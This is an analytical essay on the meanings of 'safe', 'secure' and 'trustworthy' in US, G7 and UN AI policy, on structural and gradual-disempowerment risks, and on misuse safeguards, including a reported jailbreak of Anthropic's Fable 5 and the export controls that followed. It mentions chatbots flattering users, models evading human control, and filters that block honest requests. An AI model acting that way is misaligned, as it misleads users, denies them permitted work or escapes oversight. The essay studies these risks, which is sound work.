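### The company commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration, and the White House (2023) announced in September that more had joined. The preface to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) gives companies a duty under each of three principles, and the document then lists eight commitments under the same three headings.

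| Heading | Duties in the preface | Numbered commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Test products before release, allow outside testing, assess biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, publish the results | 1. Red-teaming. 2. Sharing information about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards |
| Security | Protect models from hackers and disloyal staff, share practices that prevent misuse | 3. Protecting unreleased model weights. 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
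| Trust | Help users recognise AI-generated content, avoid promoting bias, protect privacy and children, use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 5. Watermarks or similar labels. 6. Public reports on what models can and can't do. 7. Research on bias and privacy. 8. AI for society's greatest challenges |

The White House listed duties under each word but didn't define the words, and it sorted the duties inconsistently. Sharing ways to prevent misuse is a security duty in the preface, but its nearest equivalent in the list is under Safety. Publishing test results is under Safety in the preface and under Trust in the list. Bias appears in the list under both Safety, as something for red teams to look for, and Trust. Under Security, companies promise to reward people who report "unsafe behaviors", and under Trust they promise to advance "AI safety research". The third word also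 changes, from "trustworthy" in the title to "trust" in the preface and "transparent" in the sentence that introduces the list.

The choice of headings probably did little harm, because a company that signed accepted all eight commitments, whichever heading each came under. A regulator responsible only for "security" would have had more trouble with the list.

The heading "Trust" covers half the commitments, and they have little in common. Labeling a generated video helps viewers know what they are looking at, whereas using AI to detect cancer early is worthwhile but doesn't make a company's chatbot more trustworthy. The White House seems to have used the heading for commitments it wanted that didn't obviously belong under the other two.

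"Trust" and "trustworthy" also mean different things. Coleman and colleagues use a 2004 definition by Lee and See, who described trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. A company could increase the public's trust in this sense through good advertising, without changing its model. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. The preface combines the two ideas when it asks companies to "earn the people's trust", since "earn" suggests that the trust should be deserved.

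### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which has all three words in its title, on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) includes 33 definitions, among them "omics", "Open RAN" (a way of building mobile networks) and "watermarking", but it doesn't define "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". The drafters took the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "critical infrastructure" from existing law, and could have done the same for these three words. Instead, a section on international standards asked the Commerce Secretary for a plan within 270 days and listed "AI nomenclature and terminology" among the subjects it might cover.

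The order uses the words in several combinations:

- **"Safe and secure" together.** This is one of the order's eight principles, and a long section on "safety and security" follows from it. The section covers standards for testing, chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure, labels for AI-generated content, models with public weights, and the release of government data.
- **"Safe" with "reliable".** Under this heading, companies must report how they train certain powerful models, how they protect the weights and how the models perform in red-team tests.
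- **"Safety" alone.** The clearest example is a health programme that would track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm through bias or discrimination. Case (a) belongs here.
- **"Security" alone.** The Department of Energy was to build tools for assessing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, in order to reduce "AI security risks". The removal of a public model's safeguards is also a "security risk".
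- **"Trustworthy".** It has no section of its own and appears mostly inside the full phrase. Equity, privacy, consumers and workers have separate principles and sections. Guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring, which would cover case (e), is in the section on civil rights.

Protecting weights is the clearest example of security in the engineers' sense, and Biden's executive order placed it under "Safe and Reliable AI". The same passage calls for companies to report what they have done to meet "safety objectives", such as strengthening a model's security, which makes security a means to safety. Elsewhere, the order treats the two words as equals. Coleman and colleagues observe that it uses "AI safety" to guide standards against harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical and nuclear threats.

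But most of the order could work without definitions, because Biden gave named officials tasks with deadlines. Until the Commerce Secretary set other conditions, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if developers used mainly biological sequence data. Whether a company had to report a model therefore didn't depend on what the company thought "safe" meant.

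Naming both aims doesn't settle conflicts between them. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI acknowledges that publishing a powerful model's weights can help research into AI safety, but also creates security risks because people can remove the safeguards. The phrase "safe and secure" doesn't tell an official whether to allow publication. Biden reasonably asked the Commerce Secretary to consult the public and report back, but the decision would still depend on evidence and a judgement about priorities.

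### The definitions that NIST had already written

The order refers several times to the AI Risk Management Framework, which defines its terms more carefully. NIST, the US standards agency, published the framework in January 2023, nine months before the order. One part of it, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate items. The other five cover validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, whether people can understand the system, privacy, and fairness.

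According to NIST, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, or at least fail gracefully. NIST took the definition of "safe" from a 2022 document by ISO and IEC and adapted the definition of "resilient" from the same document. Its definition of "safe" is therefore close to the engineers' meaning, and its definition of "secure" is close to what security engineers mean by protecting a system.

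The test cases show the difference between these definitions and the order's looser usage.

| Case | NIST's characteristics | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong drug dose | Safe; valid and reliable | Health section, "AI safety program" |
| (b) Help with a weapon | Safe, if the "defined conditions" include such a user; misuse also appears under resilience | "Safety and security" section |
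| (c) Stolen weights | Secure | "Safety and security" section, under "Safe and Reliable AI" |
| (d) Agent breaks into another firm | Safe, if the break-in endangers people or property | "Safety and security" section, which covers hacking ability and models that evade human control |
| (e) Biased hiring tool | Fair | Civil rights section |
| Power cut corrupts the weights | Resilient | No clear place |

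The power cut fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions, but NIST's scheme covers it with the word "resilient". NIST calls security and resilience distinct characteristics but also writes that security includes resilience. On that reading, a company with excellent locks and no backup copy has a security problem even if no one ever tries to break in.

Case (b) remains awkward because someone has to define the conditions under which a system must be safe. A developer who defines them as ordinary, lawful use could call a model safe even though it would help a poisoner. NIST mentions misuse in its account of resilience, but that account is mostly about a system's ability to keep working, and a model that gives a poisoner accurate instructions is still working.

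NIST also uses "trustworthy" differently from the White House. In the framework it is the general term, and safety and security are two of the characteristics that make a system trustworthy. In NIST's sense, "safe, secure and trustworthy" therefore lists two characteristics and then the general quality that already includes them. The phrase isn't wrong, and there can be good reasons to name the most urgent parts separately. But a reader who assumes each word adds something will take "trustworthy" to mean everything except safety and security, as the White House did when it used "trust" as the third heading.

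This affects the hiring tool. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and lists highly secure but unfair systems as an example of an undesirable result. Under that scheme, good security can't make up for unfairness. If "trustworthy" is only the third item in a list, a company can report progress on safety and security and treat fairness as a separate, later project.

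NIST's definitions still leave difficult choices. The agency expects trade-offs between the characteristics, such as a loss of accuracy from privacy techniques when data are scarce, and says that measuring a trade-off doesn't show how to resolve it. But with separate definitions, an official can at least write down which characteristic she gave up.

### From Washington to the G7 and the United Nations

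The phrase became international on the day Biden signed his order. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7 countries had begun discussing generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and their leaders agreed a policy framework on 30 October. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is meant to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide", but it doesn't define any of the three words.

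The sixth of the G7's 11 principles calls for security in the engineers' sense, meaning physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. No principle is about safety alone. Safety appears under testing, reporting and research, usually alongside security, and one passage refers to "safety, security, and human rights", where readers would expect trust instead of human rights. The G7 also says that different jurisdictions may apply the principles in their own ways, which is easier when "safe, secure and trustworthy" is left undefined.

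The United States then took the phrase to the UN General Assembly, which on 21 March 2024 adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China. By the day of adoption, more than 120 countries backed the text, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China as a co-sponsor.

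Unlike Biden and the G7, the UN drafters did say what they meant, but they defined the phrase as a whole. In the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the phrase refers to non-military systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy-preserving, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. "Reliable" is the only quality on the list that comes close to safety in the engineers' sense. None of them is about resisting an attack. The drafters had defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" mainly with words that NIST or the White House would have put under trust. (Translators had a further problem in languages that have one word for "safety" and "security".)

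Elsewhere, the draft warns that improper or malicious uses of AI could increase the risk of accidents and compound threats from malicious actors, and it encourages investment in the security of AI systems. A security specialist and a development economist could therefore both find their subject in it, and the press coverage suggests that people read it differently. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, written for the security trade, emphasised malicious use in its headline, while Mishra emphasised human rights and sustainable development.

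This is good evidence that people with different concerns can accept the phrase, but weaker evidence that the phrase produced the agreement. The resolution is not binding, so a government gave up little by supporting it. It also promises help closing the digital divide between rich and poor countries, which many governments would have supported under almost any title. A stricter definition might still have caused trouble. If the drafters had defined "secure" as protecting a country from foreign threats, the United States and China would have had to discuss whose threats they meant.

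The drawback is that nobody can use the text to settle a later argument. Suppose one government says its duty to promote "secure" AI requires it to keep powerful models from foreigners, and another says "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI must be available to poorer countries. The resolution supports wide access much more clearly than restriction, but its definition doesn't specify what "secure" means.

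### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code on the legal site CounselStack. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the revoked order.

Later American documents mostly kept "security", as in the tasks of US CAISI, which no longer has "safety" in its name, and in the title of Trump's order of June 2026. Official texts had put the words together for two years, but no definition made one depend on another, so the new administration could keep "security" and drop the others without contradicting those texts. A definition would hardly have stopped a president who wanted different policies, but it would have made it clearer what he was giving up.

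NIST's definitions outlasted the order because the agency had written them before it was issued. In July 2026 they were still on NIST's website, under a notice that a revised version was in progress.

The full phrase survives mainly in texts that an American president can't revoke. It remains in the title of the UN resolution. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was still using it in September 2025 to describe the aim of the G7's code of conduct, and CAIDP's account of the Hiroshima process included it in June 2026. American companies stayed in the process after Trump revoked the order, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations whose first public reports under it appeared in April 2025. The July 2023 commitments may also survive on paper, because the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into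 force.

Some officials had changed the words even while Biden's order was in force. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. They still called for the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" design and use of AI in the text (Digital Watch, *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*), but the title keeps only "safe" and adds two words about sharing the benefits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter called "Safety and Security", which keeps two of the words but leaves out "trustworthy". For the applicant whom the hiring tool rejected, "trustworthy" could be the most important of the three, since governments had usually put fairness under it.

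## The case that neither word is enough

Official texts protected the rejected applicant in case (e) mainly through a third word, because "safety" and "security" tended to leave out unfair hiring. Some people argue that policies built on these two words will also overlook several of the largest harms AI could do, however carefully officials define each word, because those harms are neither accidents nor attacks.

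### Four harms and two tests

The hiring tool is one such harm. The others are job loss from systems that work well, the concentration of power in a few firms or states, and the loss of public trust in information. All of these are hard to classify with either of the main tests.

| Harm | Cause test | Target test |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool excludes a group (e) | Nothing broke, and nobody meant harm | Safety, but the tool has no fault to repair |
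| Job loss | Employers foresee the harm without wanting it | Safety, if the software and not the employer did the harm |
| Concentrated power | The winners meant to win, often lawfully | Unclear, since the system may serve every user well |
| Distrusted information | Fakes, honest errors and true reports are mixed together | Both, since AI text misleads readers and can later corrupt training data |

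The cause test has no category for a harm that somebody foresees and accepts. Suppose an agency owner replaces 40 translators with a program that translates well. She knows they will lose their income, so this is hardly an accident, but she isn't attacking them either. Even if an official counted all unintended harm as a safety problem, the usual remedy for an accident, finding and correcting the fault, wouldn't help here. More testing would only improve the program, which might then replace more translators.

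The target test gives an answer more easily, since the people who suffer are outside the system, but it applies to only one system at a time. A translation program that barely affects wages when one agency uses it might affect them a great deal when 10,000 do, and an inspector could examine every copy without finding anything wrong. Concentrated power is an even harder case, because the harm lies in what the owner can do to everyone else. A government that kept the best models for itself might describe this as national security.

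The evidence for these harms is uneven. Bengio and colleagues, who cover research published before December 2025, cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. They also cite a study of one online marketplace, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. They report that AI can make medicine and other complex subjects easier to understand, but that chatbots often match a user's stated preferences even when this makes their answers less accurate. The case for looking beyond the two words therefore depends partly on what more capable systems might do.

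### The slope and the avalanche

By 2019 analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before a harm, either the system that failed or the person who misused it. They wanted analysts to also consider "structure", the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions, because a technology can do harm by changing those conditions.

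They illustrate this with the railways before the First World War. Mobilising an army by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and commit completely. One prominent interpretation is that this helped start and widen a war that arose largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

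Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking how much the risk would change if one person or organisation behaved better. If it would fall sharply, it makes sense to concentrate on that person or organisation. If it would hardly change, the causes are structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

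Some invented figures make the question more concrete. Ten companies are racing to sell similar self-driving cars, and each has an independent 5% chance of a fatal crash in a given year. The chance of at least one fatal crash is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If one company withdraws, the figure falls only to about 37%, and it may not fall at all if that company's customers go to the other nine. A rule that halved the risk at all ten companies would reduce the figure to about 22%. This is roughly why Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions for such risks. They also want social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists who advise on AI, since many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

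Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the circumstances of a decision is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. The fighting need not involve any AI system, so an investigator looking for the system that caused the harm might not find one. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

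Circumstances can also explain what looks like a plain accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

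The Uber crash also shows why "structural" doesn't work well as a third category alongside accidents and attacks, since the crash was an accident and had structural causes. Incentives contribute to most harms, including the theft of weights in case (c), so an official who filed every harm with structural causes under that heading would put nearly all of them there. Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoid this problem by calling structure a perspective that complements the other two. They also don't treat every harm in the table as structural, since they give accidental algorithmic bias as an example of a risk that single companies or countries can appropriately address.

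### Disempowerment without a takeover

Six years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applied similar reasoning to existential risk from AI. Most writing on that risk concerns deliberate misuse, such as engineered pandemics, or misaligned systems that seize control. The paper argues that humanity could lose control of its civilisation without either, as AI slowly takes over the work that institutions now depend on people to do.

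Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people tolerably well now. People influence them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people, and the researchers think it is easy to underestimate how much this matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A customer can reliably buy coffee because many people work to supply it, and she can pay because she does useful work herself. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

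If AI did most of the work more cheaply, little money would go to workers, and their preferences would have less effect on what companies produce. States have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even some autocratic governments a reason to provide schools and the rule of law. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care whether citizens were represented. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies.

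The changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion to make further replacement easier. Early wage figures might be reassuring, because in one simplified model in the paper wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might still live comfortably on investments or a basic income but have little say over the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

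Every AI system could do what its owner wanted throughout this process, so even eliminating misalignment would not prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, so an official who applied the cause test strictly would call it a safety problem. But she would have no single event or faulty system to investigate. According to the paper, much of the risk management is likely to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which is closer to the work of a welfare ministry than a testing institute.

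The argument is weakest in its prediction that AI will compete with people in nearly all cognitive work and keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related scenario, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every valuable task more cheaply than people. If new kinds of work keep appearing, institutions will still need people and the argument will be much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

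### "Systemic risks" in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond closely to attacks and accidents. Systemic risks result from "widespread deployment" of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This definition solves the problem of the 10,000 translation programs, because it lets an assessor add up the effects of individually harmless systems.

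The 2026 edition covers only two systemic risks, to the labour market and to human autonomy, which it describes as people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. In one study it cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by about 6% three months after they began using AI support. Nobody had attacked the clinicians, and the AI may have worked perfectly. The section on autonomy also covers an unreliable information supply.

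Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, lists six systemic risks from the previous edition: labour markets, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Only labour markets remain under that heading in the new edition. Market concentration isn't among the subjects Bengio and colleagues say they dropped. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power", although no section deals with it. Of the four harms in the table, job loss gets a full section, distrusted information gets part of one, and the hiring tool and concentrated power get none.

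The word "systemic" is also ambiguous. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act uses it for general-purpose models' risks of large-scale harm. A model that helped terrorists make a weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Safety as a property of people and machines together

Another group of critics calls for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made this case in *Science* in 2023. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argue that the prevailing technical agenda can't settle how to hold companies accountable or govern a technology that may transform society. They want safety work to take account of the values of many groups.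 Lazar says in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they aimed to place the risks of AI within the larger systems it belongs to.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had earlier tested the technical vocabulary on real failures. They object to judging accidents by the designer's intentions, as Amodei and colleagues did, because the people who control a system sometimes knowingly pursue aims that conflict with other people's well-being. They also examined the Uber crash, where managers could review the operators' behaviour behind the wheel but rarely did. The official investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

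Raji and Dobbe also count harms that happen before a system is finished. Companies collect millions of faces to train facial recognition, and they pay annotators badly to label material that is sometimes graphic. Both main tests miss these harms because no working system exists yet that could fail, harm the world or come under attack.

In 2025 Dobbe restated the case in a reply to the first full *International AI Safety Report*. Engineers already judge the safety of a whole machine, as with the lawnmower, and Dobbe also counts the people and organisations around it. A perfectly reliable facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be part of safe aviation, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that nobody can call a general-purpose model safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose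 AI" is an oxymoron.

Dobbe's argument supports the view that the usual meaning of "safety" is too narrow, but he seems to see no need to replace the word, since he writes that methods from system safety have also served fairness, justice, privacy and security. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, also keeps the word. It recommends senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses, and insists that such measures improve safety but never solve it.

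Some critics doubt that better definitions would help much. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argues that leading companies find it convenient to treat catastrophic risk mainly as a technical alignment problem, since solving that problem could bring them enormous wealth and power. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examine how power shapes what companies say about safety. If these critics are right, a company could adopt "systemic" or "sociotechnical" as easily as it adopted "safe".

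The sociotechnical approach works best where one organisation made identifiable choices, as Uber did, or as the makers of the hiring tool did when they chose what to measure. It is less useful in the case of the 40 translators, because the agency that replaced them may have an excellent safety culture.

### Responsible, trustworthy, rights, fairness

Other words compete for the same ground, and each covers some of the four harms.

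"Responsible" describes how people behave. It suits the hiring tool, because a responsible company would check whom the tool screens out before selling it. It is little help with job loss or concentrated power because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, one company's restraint in a competitive market may leave the risk almost unchanged.

"Trustworthy" describes a system. NIST's version covers the hiring tool because it includes fairness, but it leaves out who owns the system and how many people it replaces. A trustworthy translation program would probably put more translators out of work than an unreliable one. Trustworthy chatbots also wouldn't be enough to protect the information supply if readers couldn't tell them from the others and began to doubt true reports too.

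"Rights" gives the rejected applicant a claim she can take to court, which the other words don't. Yet even a document about rights can rely partly on "safe". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems". Rights also work less well when a harm has no specific victim. Few people have a right to keep a particular job, and no one person owns the public's trust in the news. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* may avoid this problem by naming three things to protect: the public's rights, its safety and "public goods".

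"Fairness" fits the hiring tool most closely, but people have to choose what it means. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 40 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. If the tool picks 20 qualified people from A and 10 from B, it selects half the qualified people in each group, which sounds fair, but 20% of all applicants from A and only 10% from B. Picking 15 qualified people from each group would equalise the overall rates, but the tool would then select 37.5% of the qualified people in A and 75% in B. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that researchers have proposed many mathematical criteria for "safety" and "fairness", and that how to organise and prioritise them remains contested.

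"Fairness" also leaves out harms that affect everyone equally. A program that put both groups out of work at the same rate would count as fair under either calculation, and a monopoly can harm its customers while treating them all alike.

### Do other words and other laws already cover this?

People who use "safety" broadly can reply that no extra word is needed, because the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend already covers any harm from AI. Vice President Kamala Harris took a similarly broad view in November 2023, when she said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to communities and institutions. Data & Society reports that an American advisory committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as "an expansive field".

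The reply works for job loss, which is plainly a harm, and for the rejected applicant. It is less convincing for concentrated power, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves place work on who may legitimately hold power outside AI safety. In practice, usage is also narrower than the definitions. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, notes that Harris's speech, which many applauded for mentioning current harms, still framed policy around "safe AI". But a new label would not guarantee broader coverage either, since the *International AI Safety Report* cut its list of *systemic* risks from six to two between editions.

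A different objection is that these harms matter but labour, competition and equality law should deal with them. Kyle reasoned in a similar way when he left bias to other programmes in his department. Equality law in many countries can apply to a tool that disadvantages a group, whether or not the tool malfunctioned or anyone attacked it.

Raji and Dobbe give an example that supports this objection, though they use it to make a point about power. Netflix held a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action accused it of exposing customers' private records. American law protects video records unusually strongly, and Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have compromised as willingly without that legal pressure. They add that companies face less legal risk over screen addiction and have not meaningfully changed what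 they do in response to it. In this comparison, a specific law achieved more than general concern about harm.

The objection is therefore strong for the hiring tool, but weaker where a harm crosses borders or legal fields. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that governments can usually change incentives at home through legislatures, agencies and courts, if regulators have enough money and skill, but that no authority can do this between states. A competition regulator may also see a company's market share but not what its profits do to elections, the kind of connection that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

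Labour law could even add to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing a person brings the costs of minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while using an AI system brings few equivalent costs. The owner of the translation agency would avoid these costs by replacing her staff, so the laws that protect her translators also give her a reason to replace them.

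## Misuse safeguards: safety or security?

Most of the harms that neither word covers well, such as the translators' lost jobs, involve no malicious person. Case (b), help with a weapon, does, and hardly anyone doubts that the model should refuse. But it is a security problem under the cause test, because a malicious person is acting, and a safety problem under the target test, because the model's answer endangers people in the outside world.

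A jailbreak complicates the answer only under the target test. Under the cause test, the case is still a security problem because the person intends harm whether or not she has to trick the model. Under the target test, the weapon is still a safety problem because it threatens the world, but the jailbreak adds a security problem because it attacks the system. People who argue about the label are often thinking of different parts of the same conversation.

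### Four safeguards and the people who built them

Companies usually combine several misuse safeguards. Anthropic lists four for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026: training the model to refuse, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers), access controls, and monitoring of past use.

People working on safety developed trained refusal. Qi and colleagues describe it as part of a wider effort to make models behave according to human values. A company collects a large set of requests that the model should refuse, trains the model to be less likely to answer them, and measures its average failure rate on that fixed list. But someone who wants a weapon will try requests that aren't on the list and keep trying after a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that early testers of language models seldom considered such a person.

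Filters mostly have the same origin. Lin and colleagues count content moderation as a safety mechanism, but cleaning inputs to prevent manipulation as security. A filter can fail by passing a harmful request or by blocking an honest one. Suppose a model receives a million requests about computer security, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 honest ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests are honest.

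A developer can let fewer harmful requests through by blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately did this, and it calls the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin". This margin inconveniences users, and security engineers have a reason to care about it too, since they also want a system to be available to the people entitled to use it.

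Account checks come from computer security, where a system establishes who someone is before deciding what they may do. Lin and colleagues compare them to the badges people show at the entrance to a building. They are usually judged by whether an impostor can get in. Such checks matter most when the same request can be innocent or criminal. For example, a firm's own security testers and an attacker may both ask how to break into its network. Anthropic says that only context separates the two, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. It therefore blocks many such requests on Fable 5 until it can restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also gave Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

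Analysts who review past conversations for patterns of misuse work much like security staff who search a network's records for traces of intruders. They could measure the share of harmful conversations they find, which is an average, or how long a careful person can go unnoticed, which is closer to the attacker's point of view. This monitoring usually can't stop the model's first harmful answer, but it may lead the company to close the account before the model gives many more.

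### Two readings of a jailbreak

People who aren't worried about jailbreaks often say that when someone tricks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions tend to be naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before.

Qi and colleagues argue that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the model then writes. In their view, researchers can study attacks on guardrails and defences against them without first measuring the harm. In 2024 they thought jailbroken models posed a moderate danger, but expected it to grow as models improved. They wanted engineers to learn how to protect guardrails before much depended on them.

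This doesn't make all of case (b) a security matter. Qi and colleagues say that malicious use goes directly against the aims of safety, and that refusals are a safety measure. Security is needed to protect those refusals from people who want to get around them.

The first of the guardrail argument's two weaknesses is that it treats every break alike, although companies use guardrails against very different things. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 kinds of harmful content and puts profanity in the same group as chemical and biological weapons. A tester who reported only the number of broken guardrails would count a failure to block swearing the same as a failure to block help with a nerve agent.

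The other weakness is that a model without guardrails can't be jailbroken. It might give a recipe for poison to anyone who asks, and by this reading that would not be a security failure. The guardrail argument is therefore useful for judging whether a company has kept its promises, but much less useful for judging whether those promises were adequate.

On the safety reading, only the harm matters. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that works much like this, with advice from partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. The scores determine a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools is rated 0 without further scoring.

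The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating. The same jailbreak would get 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model behaves identically in both cases, so a jailbreak's severity on this scale depends partly on what other tools can do.

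That helps an official decide whether to act, but it can understate a problem, because a technique that unlocks nothing new in this year's model might unlock something dangerous in next year's. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when the developer has no quick remedy, though they can never lower it.

### The dispute over Fable 5

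The two readings conflicted in June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to the Washington research group CNAS (2026), nobody had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

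The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

Anthropic's defence relied on the harm reading. Its staff tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and CNAS called the severity of the flaw "contested".

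The government's order is easier to understand on the guardrail reading. Anthropic had presented the safeguards as the reason it could offer Fable 5 to the public, so a report that someone had bypassed them undermined the case for the release, even if this break did little harm. Or officials may simply have judged the harm to be greater than Anthropic did.

Anthropic didn't judge its safeguards by harm alone. It trained a new classifier to block a technique it regarded as nearly harmless, and accepted that this would interrupt more programmers doing honest work. The harm the technique had done could hardly justify those interruptions, but Anthropic also had to convince the government that its safeguards worked. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

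### Careless people, malicious people and "unauthorized use"

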